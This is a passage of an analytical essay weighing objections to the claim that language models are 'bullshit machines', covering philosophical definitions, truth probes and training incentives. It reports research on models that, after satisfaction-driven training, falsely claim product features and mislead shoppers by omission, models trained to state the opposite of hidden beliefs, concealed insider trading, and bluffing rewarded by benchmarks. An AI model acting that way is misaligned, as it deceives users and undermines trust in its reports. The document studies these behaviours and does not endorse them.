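# Objections to Carl Bergstrom's "bullshit machine" view of language models, and the replies

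## What the "bullshit machine" claim says, and whether a machine can be indifferent to truth

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, and his colleague Jevin West call these systems "bullshit machines", meaning that they produce persuasive text without regard to whether it is true. Some philosophers object that a program has no mind, so it cannot disregard anything. Other critics point to signs that models carry information about what is true, gains in accuracy, and mathematical proofs that models have produced.

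Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word at every point in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. Truth influences training through what people tend to write. In *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) points out that "The capital of France is Paris" will appear in the training text far more often than "The capital of France is Berlin."

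A later stage of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind people prefer. In *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of their online course, Bergstrom and West describe this as teaching the machines "what humans want to hear from them". A judge who spots a mistake will presumably mark the answer down, so RLHF can reward accuracy. It can also reward flattery, and Bergstrom and West blame it for chatbots' habit of praising users' questions.

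### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" its technical sense in "On Bullshit", a 1986 essay that became a book in 2005. For Frankfurt, a liar knows the truth and steers the listener away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't keep track of what is true. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who declares that the people make this town the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether that's true. Such a speaker hides the fact that he was never trying to report anything. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's remarks that "bullshit need not be false" and that the bullshitter deceives us about "his enterprise". The possibility that bullshit can be true matters a good deal for chatbots.

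Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, applied the idea to language models in an April 2023 opinion essay for the magazine Undark, *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*. Ethan Mollick had already called ChatGPT "a consummate bullshitter" in the Harvard Business Review in 2022, but Bergstrom and Ogbunu objected specifically to the word "hallucination", the usual technical term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. They argued that a hallucination is a false perception, and models don't perceive. The word also implies a malfunction, they said, whereas a chatbot that puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion is doing what its makers built it to do, filling a gap in its training data with something plausible. They thought "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that replace missing ones, was closer, though it also implies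 a malfunction.

The fuller version came in February 2025, when Bergstrom and West (2025) launched *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, a free online course of eighteen short lessons. They still revise it, and its public *Changelog* lists substantive corrections and additions up to 15 September 2026. In a 2026 talk in Copenhagen, *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*, Bergstrom reflected on what he and West had learned from teaching the material to undergraduates.

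In *The Nature of Bullshit*, the second lesson, Bergstrom and West define bullshit as communication "intended to appear authoritative or persuasive" without regard to its truth or logical consistency. This is close to Frankfurt's definition, but their bullshitter intends to persuade rather than to hide what he is up to, and they include disregard for logic as well as for truth. The lesson again objects to the word "hallucination", and the course's guide for instructors, *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, adds that the word serves to "both anthropomorphize and excuse these machines".

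Both authors think the machines can be useful. In the second lesson, they call the machines' ability to bullshit their "greatest strength" and grant that it can be "genuinely useful". In January 2026 they also recommended chatbots for finding information on large corporate and government websites, such as where to appeal a parking ticket in Philadelphia. Showing that chatbots are useful therefore doesn't refute the claim, and a refutation has to challenge its premises.

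### Three premises

The course doesn't set out its argument in numbered steps, but three separate claims hold it up.

The knowledge premise is that models "don't know the truth", as the second lesson puts it, and lack even "a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood", according to the first. Correct answers alone can't refute this, since a model that imitates mostly true text will produce many of them. Better evidence would be a state inside a model that distinguishes true statements from false ones, even on subjects the researchers didn't use to find it, and that changes what the model writes when they alter it.

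The design premise concerns what the makers intended. According to Bergstrom and West, a model that fabricates something is doing what its designers built it to do, which is to "guess, and sound confident while doing it." Training that rewards correct answers, or an honest "I don't know", would count against this if the model then made fewer false statements and sounded less confident where it was more likely to be wrong.

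According to the reasoning premise, models have "no rules of logic", and the reasoning they display is itself, in words that the authors added in July 2025, among the "classic examples of bullshit". Here the evidence would have to come in two parts. One is valid arguments of many steps on problems whose solutions the training text doesn't contain, ideally with a mechanical checker to confirm them. The other is some sign that the reasoning a model writes down is what actually produced its answer. (Bergstrom and West took back a flat denial of logical reasoning in the same month that they launched the course.)

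The charge of bullshit rests more on the design premise than on the knowledge premise, and so does the authors' answer to the objection that a machine has no mind. In the second lesson a bullshitter "either doesn't know the truth, or doesn't care", so a model could hold a great deal of knowledge and still fit the description, as long as nothing made its answers depend on that knowledge. The knowledge premise mainly supports the further claim that models can't lie.

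### Whether indifference needs a mind

Bergstrom and Ogbunu anticipated that objection in their Undark essay. They conceded that bullshitting seems to take deliberate effort and that a language model may not be capable of any. They answered that somebody must have the intent, but "that someone doesn't have to be the AI itself". In their view, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade and take no care to maximize its truth or consistency.

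This version of the charge avoids the puzzle about machine minds by treating "ChatGPT is indifferent to truth" as a statement about priorities at OpenAI, the company that makes it. But a company can change its priorities from one model to the next. If the makers do take care over truth, the charge no longer applies, whatever the model itself knows. If their efforts still produce poor results, the product is unreliable, which is a different complaint.

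Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, tried to show that the machine itself bullshits in "ChatGPT is bullshit", published in the journal Ethics and Information Technology in June 2024. Times Higher Education reported within the year that people had read the paper more than 400,000 times. It divides bullshit into two kinds. Humphries defines soft bullshit in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* as "simply an utterance produced without regard for the truth". Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, which makes it closer to Frankfurt's account.

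The case for soft bullshit is meant to hold whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention of conveying truths. If it has some, they come from its training, which aims at text that reads as though a human wrote it, so conveying truths still isn't among them. ChatGPT counts as indifferent to truth in both cases. The three philosophers raise the obvious objection that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and nobody calls a rock a bullshitter. They reply that a rock produces no text, while ChatGPT produces sentences that look like assertions and that its makers designed to convince.

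They are more tentative about hard bullshit. Training resembles artificial selection, the kind that breeders practise, and some philosophers of mind have long held that selection gives a thing a purpose in much the way that intentions do. If ChatGPT has a purpose in this sense, it is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner, and that is a deception about its enterprise. The argument needs contested views about minds, as its proponents admit. (Liang and co-authors, computer scientists who have tried to measure bullshit in models, likewise credit them with effective beliefs and intents.)

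On the Glasgow view, a chatbot bullshits when it is right as well as when it is wrong, and its errors only make the bullshitting easier to notice. Frankfurt had already allowed that bullshit can be true, but it is odd that so little could count against the Glasgow verdict. On the first alternative, where the machine has no intentions, it would still be a soft bullshitter if it never made a mistake, or if it checked every sentence against an encyclopaedia.

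Fisher thinks the argument fails even if indifference can be merely the lack of an attitude, because bullshitters must also *say* things. On the standard view, a speaker says something only by having the right intentions. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" aren't greeting anyone. If language models lack minds, they don't say anything either, and calling them bullshitters is a category mistake.

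Fisher offers a definition of bullshitting that fits something without a mind. Mindless bullshitting is responding to a request for facts with content that could be true or false, "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". The test is whether the process includes a step that could have stopped a false answer, rather than whether the speaker has a certain attitude. As far as she can tell, plain next-word prediction has no such step, so models that run on it bullshit, but a model could include one. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time that John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a summer's day in 1992, a misstep, laughing onlookers and a good-natured Major soaked from head to toe. When she made the same request in November, it answered that no record of the incident existed. She first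 took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but a footnote adds that other users could still get the false story. The example therefore shows little about how ChatGPT works, though it illustrates the difference between answering with and without a check for truth.

Her remedies include checking a draft against online sources before the user sees it, retrieval (having the model look things up and answer from what it finds), and passing calculations to conventional software. She deliberately sets a low standard. The sources needn't be good and the answer needn't be true, just as a person who sincerely repeats a bad newspaper isn't bullshitting. Fisher even accepts that a perverse machine which checked its answers and released only the false ones would escape the charge, because it would be doing something more like lying. The weak point in her definition is the word "assessed".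 Her examples are all checks that engineers add from outside the model. If a model's own processing already registered whether a sentence was true and that affected the output, it is unclear why this shouldn't count as an assessment too.

In their 2024 preprint *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry criticise "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" as metaphors from talk about the human mind, and would rather drop all three. Chatbots pick up probabilistic patterns in their training data, which leaves them prone to factual mistakes, and it's hard to see what the metaphors add to that explanation. In a later version for the journal *Synthese*, Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by giving up the metaphors.

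Their challenge has force because Bergstrom and Ogbunu rejected "hallucination" for much the same fault. The Glasgow paper suggests a reply, which is that the choice of word changes what people expect. Someone who thinks a model misperceives will try to fix it with better inputs, while someone who thinks it bullshits will expect it to use those inputs to sound more convincing. Trials of models with access to good sources can distinguish between these predictions. Slater (2024), in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American piece with the same co-authors, also ties the choice of word to the question of responsibility. That gives a practical reason to care about the word even if it explains nothing about the mechanism.

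Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, complains that earlier critics answered the Glasgow argument only in part or on terms other than its own. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he replies from within Frankfurt's framework and finds the critique of ChatGPT incoherent in its broader aims. In a magazine article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he argues that Frankfurt's concern was moral. On his account, the bullshitter pursues some ulterior motive without regard for truth, and without that motive the concept no longer makes sense. Someone rehearsing a play or singing a song is indifferent to the truth of the words but isn't bullshitting, and Routledge argues that a chatbot has no ulterior motive either.

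One of Frankfurt's own examples is hard to reconcile with the idea that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. Frankfurt discusses the remark as a case of bullshit, although it's hard to find an ulterior motive in it. Routledge's point also has little force against the Undark version, which attributes the motive to the people who design the product. Companies want users to be impressed and to come back. That looks like an ulterior motive, though whether they pursue it without regard for truth is a separate question.

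Routledge's other argument seems stronger. A compass needle responds to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find north because the field roughly lines up with geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. A model can therefore track truth indirectly, as well as its training data and fine-tuning allow, and Routledge concludes that calling it indifferent to truth is misleading. The analogy also suggests that a model should be unreliable where common phrasing differs from the truth, on popular misconceptions and on obscure matters that few people have written about, just as a compass is unreliable near the poles, where magnetic and geographic north differ.

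The academic paper connects this with theories of function, including one that Larry Wright published in 1973. Roughly, Wright holds that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why the thing is there. This should worry the Glasgow philosophers, because their own argument relies on selection. If developers keep the versions of a model that answer correctly and discard the ones that don't, there is as much reason to count answering correctly as part of the model's function as there is to count sounding human.

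### Judging the output instead

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), writing in the same journal as the others, proposed judging the output instead of its producer. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt reports their reasons in *Output first*, a set of slides for a talk. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness do seem to track truth, so total indifference can't be what makes some of their output bullshit. The comparison with a human bullshitter is also weak, because the human could have cared about the truth and chose not to. And the Glasgow account condemns everything a model writes, but people want a word for only the bad part.

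Wyatt accordingly proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The definition draws on Florian Cova's idea that bullshit looks valuable until one inspects it, as when a waiter in Nice announces the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence and then brings sardines in oil. By this definition, ChatGPT produces bullshit when it lists five philosophy articles that don't exist, but Claude doesn't when it referees a draft and finds real flaws in the argument. Whether a model is a bullshitter then depends on the setting. A model trained only on medical articles, and trained never to decline a question, will tend to produce bullshit if someone asks for the birth year of Sally Hemings, a woman Thomas Jefferson enslaved, whereas a model with a large library of early American history that is trained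 to answer only when it has the information won't tend to do so.

Wyatt's standard is a sensible way to judge answers, and it makes the charge easy to test by counting the bad ones. But it loses Frankfurt's distinction between indifference to the truth and lying or honest error. By this standard, a historian who checks the archive and still gets a date wrong has produced bullshit if the date was all that anyone wanted, and so has a liar. The standard also can't be applied until somebody has checked the answer, whereas Bergstrom and West are warning people about what to do before then, when sound and fabricated answers have the same confident tone.

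### One correct answer under each definition

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France, and it answers "Paris". The answer is correct, but the accounts differ on whether it is bullshit.

| Account | Is "Paris" bullshit? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Only if the chatbot has a mind | Whether a speaker is hiding indifference to truth |
| Bergstrom and Ogbunu; Bergstrom and West | Yes, if the design premise holds | Whether the makers aimed at persuasion and took no care over truth |
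| Hicks, Humphries and Slater, soft | Yes | Whether anything intends to convey a truth |
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater, hard | Perhaps | Whether a function of imitating people amounts to an intention |
| Fisher | Yes from plain prediction, no after a look-up | Whether the process assessed the answer |
| Pantsar and Fabry | The word explains nothing here | Whether the metaphor improves understanding |
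| Routledge | No | Whether there is an ulterior motive |
| Gunkel and Coghlan; Wyatt | No | Whether the answer is any good |

If France moved its capital to Lyon, a model that only continues familiar text would go on answering "Paris", and Wyatt's verdict on it would change from fine to bullshit, although the model itself would be the same. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would call its answer soft bullshit both before and after the move. A model that consults a current source before it answers would switch to "Lyon", and on Fisher's account it wasn't bullshitting before the move either. For someone deciding how far to trust the next answer, Fisher's question and the Undark question about what the makers took care over look like the most useful ones, and both have factual answers. Fisher hedged her view that plain prediction involves no assessment of truth with "as far as we know", and it is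 the sort of claim that experiments on the inside of a model can check.

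## Whether language models represent what is true, and whether they say it

In their second lesson, Bergstrom and West argue that language models couldn't mislead anyone on purpose, because "they don't know the truth." They base this on how the models work, which they describe as putting words in statistically likely orders. They don't appeal to experiments on the inside of a model, though researchers have now done many.

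Such experiments can establish three different things, which are easily confused. Researchers may be able to decode from a model's activity whether a statement is true, the model may use that information when it produces an answer, and the answer may be consistent with that information. Information can be decodable without being used, as when scientists learn about past droughts from tree rings that the tree itself doesn't use as a record.

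### How researchers build a truth probe

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Collect a few thousand short statements on matters that the model has probably met in training, about half of them false, and label each one.
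2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activity of one of its layers at the last word, as a long list of numbers. Information in these models flows only forward, so activity at earlier words can't reflect the whole sentence.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from those numbers alone. It never sees the text.
4. Test it on a topic that was missing from its training.

The last step matters most. If a probe trained on statements about cities and animals can also sort true statements about inventions from false ones, it hasn't just memorised facts about cities.

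In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network as a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activity of a model from Facebook. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, training on five topics and testing on the sixth, and the probe's accuracy was fairly high. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then showed that a linear probe is enough. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Training one amounts to finding a direction in the space of possible activity along which true statements lie further than false ones.

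*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether such a probe could be picking up on wording by comparing Marks and Tegmark's results with those of a classifier that saw only the words. Both the probes and the classifier were trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers, then tested on translations from Spanish. The classifier scored 49%, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 97% on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model. The two kinds of statement have little in common except that each can be true or false.

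### Truth, or something that goes along with it

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six did worse than chance. Adding some negated sentences to the training data helped surprisingly little. They concluded that the probes had learned some property that correlates with truth in simple sentences, and suggested candidates including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". More data won't easily rule these out, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled.

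This is a serious problem for anyone using probes to argue against the knowledge premise, because a model that represented only what people tend to say would fit Bergstrom and West's description.

Later work has mostly explained the trouble with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, found two directions, one for truth and another that reverses when a sentence contains a "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two up. Results also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from some early layers sorted negated statements almost perfectly backwards, while probes from middle layers sorted them well. Levinstein and Herrmann had looked only at late layers. A probe that is always wrong still carries a lot of information, so *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against treating a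 score below chance as proof that a model has lost track of the truth.

There is some evidence that the internal truth direction does not just track common opinion. The questions in TruthfulQA invite popular misconceptions, so a detector of popular belief should do badly on them. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on these questions. It got 29.9% right when they scored it by the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, and 69.8% when they read the answer off an internal truth direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also reports that the direction separating falsehoods that people of some past era believed from ones they didn't is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. Neither result rules out the "scientific community" candidate, and the role-playing paper acknowledges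 that its probe may track coherence or likelihood.

The best recent study of how well probes transfer is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). It covers five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and widely shared moral judgments. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one kind worked on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model answers a science question one way when asked plainly, then switches to agree with a user who claims a doctorate. On those lies it scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the data at once did well on all of it. Ying and colleagues infer that models have some directions that work for nearly all kinds of truth and others that work for only one. This would explain why Azizian and colleagues (2025)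 found so little transfer in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

This study gives the sceptics some support, because it counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true and finds that probes transfer between such sentences and facts about boiling water. The shared direction may therefore mark something closer to "the right thing to say here" than to "how the world is". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the separation between true and false statements degrades when researchers superficially change how the statements are presented, even for models that usually answer correctly.

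So information about whether a statement is true can be decoded from language models, at least capable ones, though *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) didn't find consistent truth directions in weaker models. Being able to decode this information is hard to reconcile with the claim that models lack even a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood, but it doesn't show that they have people's concept of truth.

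### Whether the model uses the information

To test whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers alter the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. Zou and colleagues added an "honesty" direction to the activity of a 13-billion-parameter model, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 35.9% to 42.4%. A variant that needs more computation reached 54.0%. Subtracting the direction could make a model say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. But they found these directions by contrasting instructions to be truthful with instructions to be untruthful. The direction may therefore control what sort of character the model plays, and a model could play a truthful character without making much use of a record of the facts.

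Ying and colleagues worked from the true and false statements themselves and found much smaller effects. Pushing an 8-billion-parameter model along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The changes mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. They guess that a probe can build the general direction by combining the specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

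In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced the internal steps behind answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. By default, one group of internal features pushes the model towards declining to answer. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name activates other features that suppress this default, and the model answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default stays on and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the known-name features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

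This signal inside the model determines whether the model answers. It comes close to the step that Fisher's definition of bullshit requires, one that could have stopped a false answer. But the signal is crude, because it responds to whether the name is familiar and doesn't check the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised the name and gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write.

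### Whether the model's speech follows it

Researchers noticed early on that probes were often more accurate than the models' answers, and some concluded that the models were lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cognitive Dissonance* that this conclusion was premature. A probe and an answer can disagree because they draw on different pathways through the model, even if the model has no hidden intention to say what it "knows" to be wrong.

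In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether training can break the link between what a model represents as true and its statements to people. They measure a model's "internal belief" by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its response. "Belief" is a strong word for this measure, which is a second way of questioning the model and doesn't use a probe.

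In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a language model plays a shop assistant. A customer can see the prices of three products and wants a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The model also has a table of features that the customer can't see. In one version the table shows that the cheapest product has the feature, in another that it doesn't, and in a third the entry is missing. There are 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions, for a total of 3,600 conversations. A second language model then classifies what the assistant claimed. They tested two small models from Meta, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

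Before this training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where the table had no information on it and 11.8% of cases where the table showed that it didn't. Afterwards the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. Where the product did have the feature, the rate rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. In one example, the table didn't give the screen type for two televisions. Before the training, the model said the information was missing and offered to look for other televisions. Afterwards it suggested that both might have "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors". The share of replies that evaluators gave a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

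To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues define the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the correlation between belief and claim.

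Take four statements in which a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so that σ is about 0.354. If it says yes to the first two and no to the others, then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15 and r comes to 0.99. Other patterns of claims give different results:

| Claims | r | Bullshit Index | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 | Mostly indifferent |
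| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 | Liar |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined | Says yes to everything |

The index follows Frankfurt in giving the liar and the honest speaker the same low score, because the claims of both depend on what they believe. The salesman in the last row says yes whatever the facts, which is a very clear case of indifference, but the index can't score him because he never says no, so μ₀ doesn't exist. The fine-tuned Llama was moving toward saying yes regardless of the facts.

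After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. According to Liang and colleagues, the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. Bergstrom and West's premise about knowledge seems wrong in this case, because the model could still pick out the right option in a multiple-choice question about whether the television had an OLED screen. Their charge of indifference seems right, because the model disregarded that answer and told the customer something else. The indifference was only partial, since a fully indifferent assistant would claim the feature equally often in all three versions, and this one claimed it less often when the table showed that the television lacked it.

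The facts were also in a table that the model had just read, so the experiment doesn't test whether models know things about the world.

What do two small models show about current ones? They show that RLHF can have this effect when user satisfaction is the goal, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way, since their makers train them for other things as well. Liang and colleagues did compute the index for two larger models, and got 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost total indifference. I would be wary of those numbers, as they come only from scenarios in which the truth was unfavourable. If a model's beliefs barely vary, they can't correlate with much. (The correlations printed beside these scores also look ten times too large to match them.)

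A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, as when a financial adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out the risks. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the shop after RLHF, and the harm it did to customers' choices nearly doubled. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, likewise found that some models reliably deceive with statements that aren't false, which is a problem for detectors that look for falsehood.

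A model's answer can also leave out its uncertainty. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is asked when the steam engine was invented. The model gives its answer a 60% probability, but states without qualification that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712. Even if its internal probabilities were perfectly accurate over many such questions, the user could not tell which answers to doubt.

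### Guessing, lying and not caring

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, dislikes the word "hallucination" as much as Bergstrom does, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks it makes models sound stranger and stupider than they are. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison" and occasionally get a mark for such a guess, but most students would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay that way. Alexander argues that models guess because embarrassment doesn't stop them and their training rewards lucky guesses. He says the model gives its real best answer "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small."

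Alexander's evidence is that models activate features related to deception while hallucinating, and so fail a lie detector test. This probably goes back to Zou and colleagues, because he drew the same conclusion from their work in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*, where he wrote that the internal pattern for honesty goes down "whenever" a model hallucinates. The study supports much less than that. Zou and colleagues say they have seen their detector pick up hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods, but they give no rate and leave a comprehensive evaluation to future research. Their detector also reacted when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying.

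Follow-up work gives more reason for caution. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* describes a similar detector built for another model. Extra training data made it more specific to lying, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of request. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of a leading hallucination detector's performance to spurious correlation.

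Anthropic's work on familiar names is better support for Alexander, but only in some cases. It shows that a model can detect when a name is unfamiliar. In the Karpathy example, however, the signal for a known name was active when the model gave its false answer, which looks more like misplaced confidence than a knowing guess.

Even if Alexander is right about most hallucinations, that would weaken Bergstrom and West's view less than one might expect. Most people would say a student is bullshitting if he knows he doesn't know the answer but fills a page with invented history in the hope of getting a mark.

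Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, define a lie as a false statement by a model that knows it is false. They looked for candidates by asking models the same question neutrally and then under pressure, and found many contradictory answers. But when a stronger model reviewed the candidates, about a quarter of the labels changed, and Hopkins and colleagues admit that even their best labels are hard to trust. For example, a model playing a company spokesman may be lying about a product recall, or it may be treating the spokesman's version as true while in the role. A model that gives in to a user may be reacting to a cue rather than lying.

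Their detectors scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on and only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Results from other studies are just as uneven. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1%, in tests that included a model concealing insider trading. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried four detectors on 31 open models, the largest with a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite, and on these the detectors that read internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

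That uncertainty counts against Alexander's use of "knowing", and equally against flatly claiming that models couldn't mislead anyone on purpose because they don't know the truth. Recent findings that models misreport their own work imply that ignorance of the outside world isn't the only source of their false statements. Cooney's 13 models stated one belief in their written reasoning and asserted the opposite in their answers, which at least looks like lying.

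## Whether training and web search make models answer to the facts

According to the Undark essay, ChatGPT guesses "by design", and its makers take no care "to maximize the truth". Developers have since worked hard on factual accuracy, so this criticism may no longer apply.

Developers tie answers to facts partly through RLHF, which works best on errors that raters recognise, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and works badly when raters don't know the answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can reward a model for sounding confident.

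Developers can avoid relying on raters' preferences by training the model on questions with known answers and rewarding it only when it gets them right. A confident tone then brings no reward, but the method works only where the correct answers are known, and it usually penalizes a wrong answer no more than a blank one.

Retrieval works differently because it supplies facts when the model answers. The chatbot runs a search, and software adds the results to the text the model is continuing. The answer can then depend on a page written yesterday. Retrieval fails if the search finds nothing useful or a bad source, or if the model misreports a good one.

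### Why models guess

The best-known account of the guessing is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to pretraining. A model can learn to spell by picking up patterns, but no pattern connects a stranger's name to a birthday. They prove that a freshly pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument adapts Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many of the species in a net were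 caught only once, there are probably many others that weren't caught.

A more general result connects writing falsehoods with failing to recognise them. The test for recognition uses a collection of statements, half valid and half random errors, and counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. When the model writes freely, its error rate will be at least roughly twice the share of statements this test gets wrong.

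Both results hold even if every sentence in the training text is true, so cleaning up the data wouldn't be enough. But they apply to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. Freshly pretrained models tend to meet this condition, though later training can change that. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else.

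Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still guess because of the tests developers compete on. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for giving it and none for abstaining, so a guess never scores worse. A model that always admitted its uncertainty would therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guessed when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

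They propose to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces the right-hand side to p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At a confidence of 0.6, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 0.8 it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Some human exams have penalized errors in this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

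In this paper, OpenAI's own researchers say that the usual way of evaluating models rewards bluffing. That is close to Bergstrom and West's premise about how the models are designed, so they can fairly cite the paper as support. Their opponents can cite it too, because it traces the bluffing to a scoring rule, which developers can change without inventing a different technology. This is hard to reconcile with the Undark essay's statement that the bullshit is "baked into the design of the technology itself."

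The essay's wording is also a problem, because right-or-wrong grading does reward truth. A student who guesses at every exam question is trying to get as many right as possible, and developers who train models for such exams are, in a fairly literal sense, maximizing true answers. Their neglect of the harm false answers do is a serious fault for users who can't tell which answers were guesses, but it isn't the same as having no regard for truth.

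### How often current models are wrong

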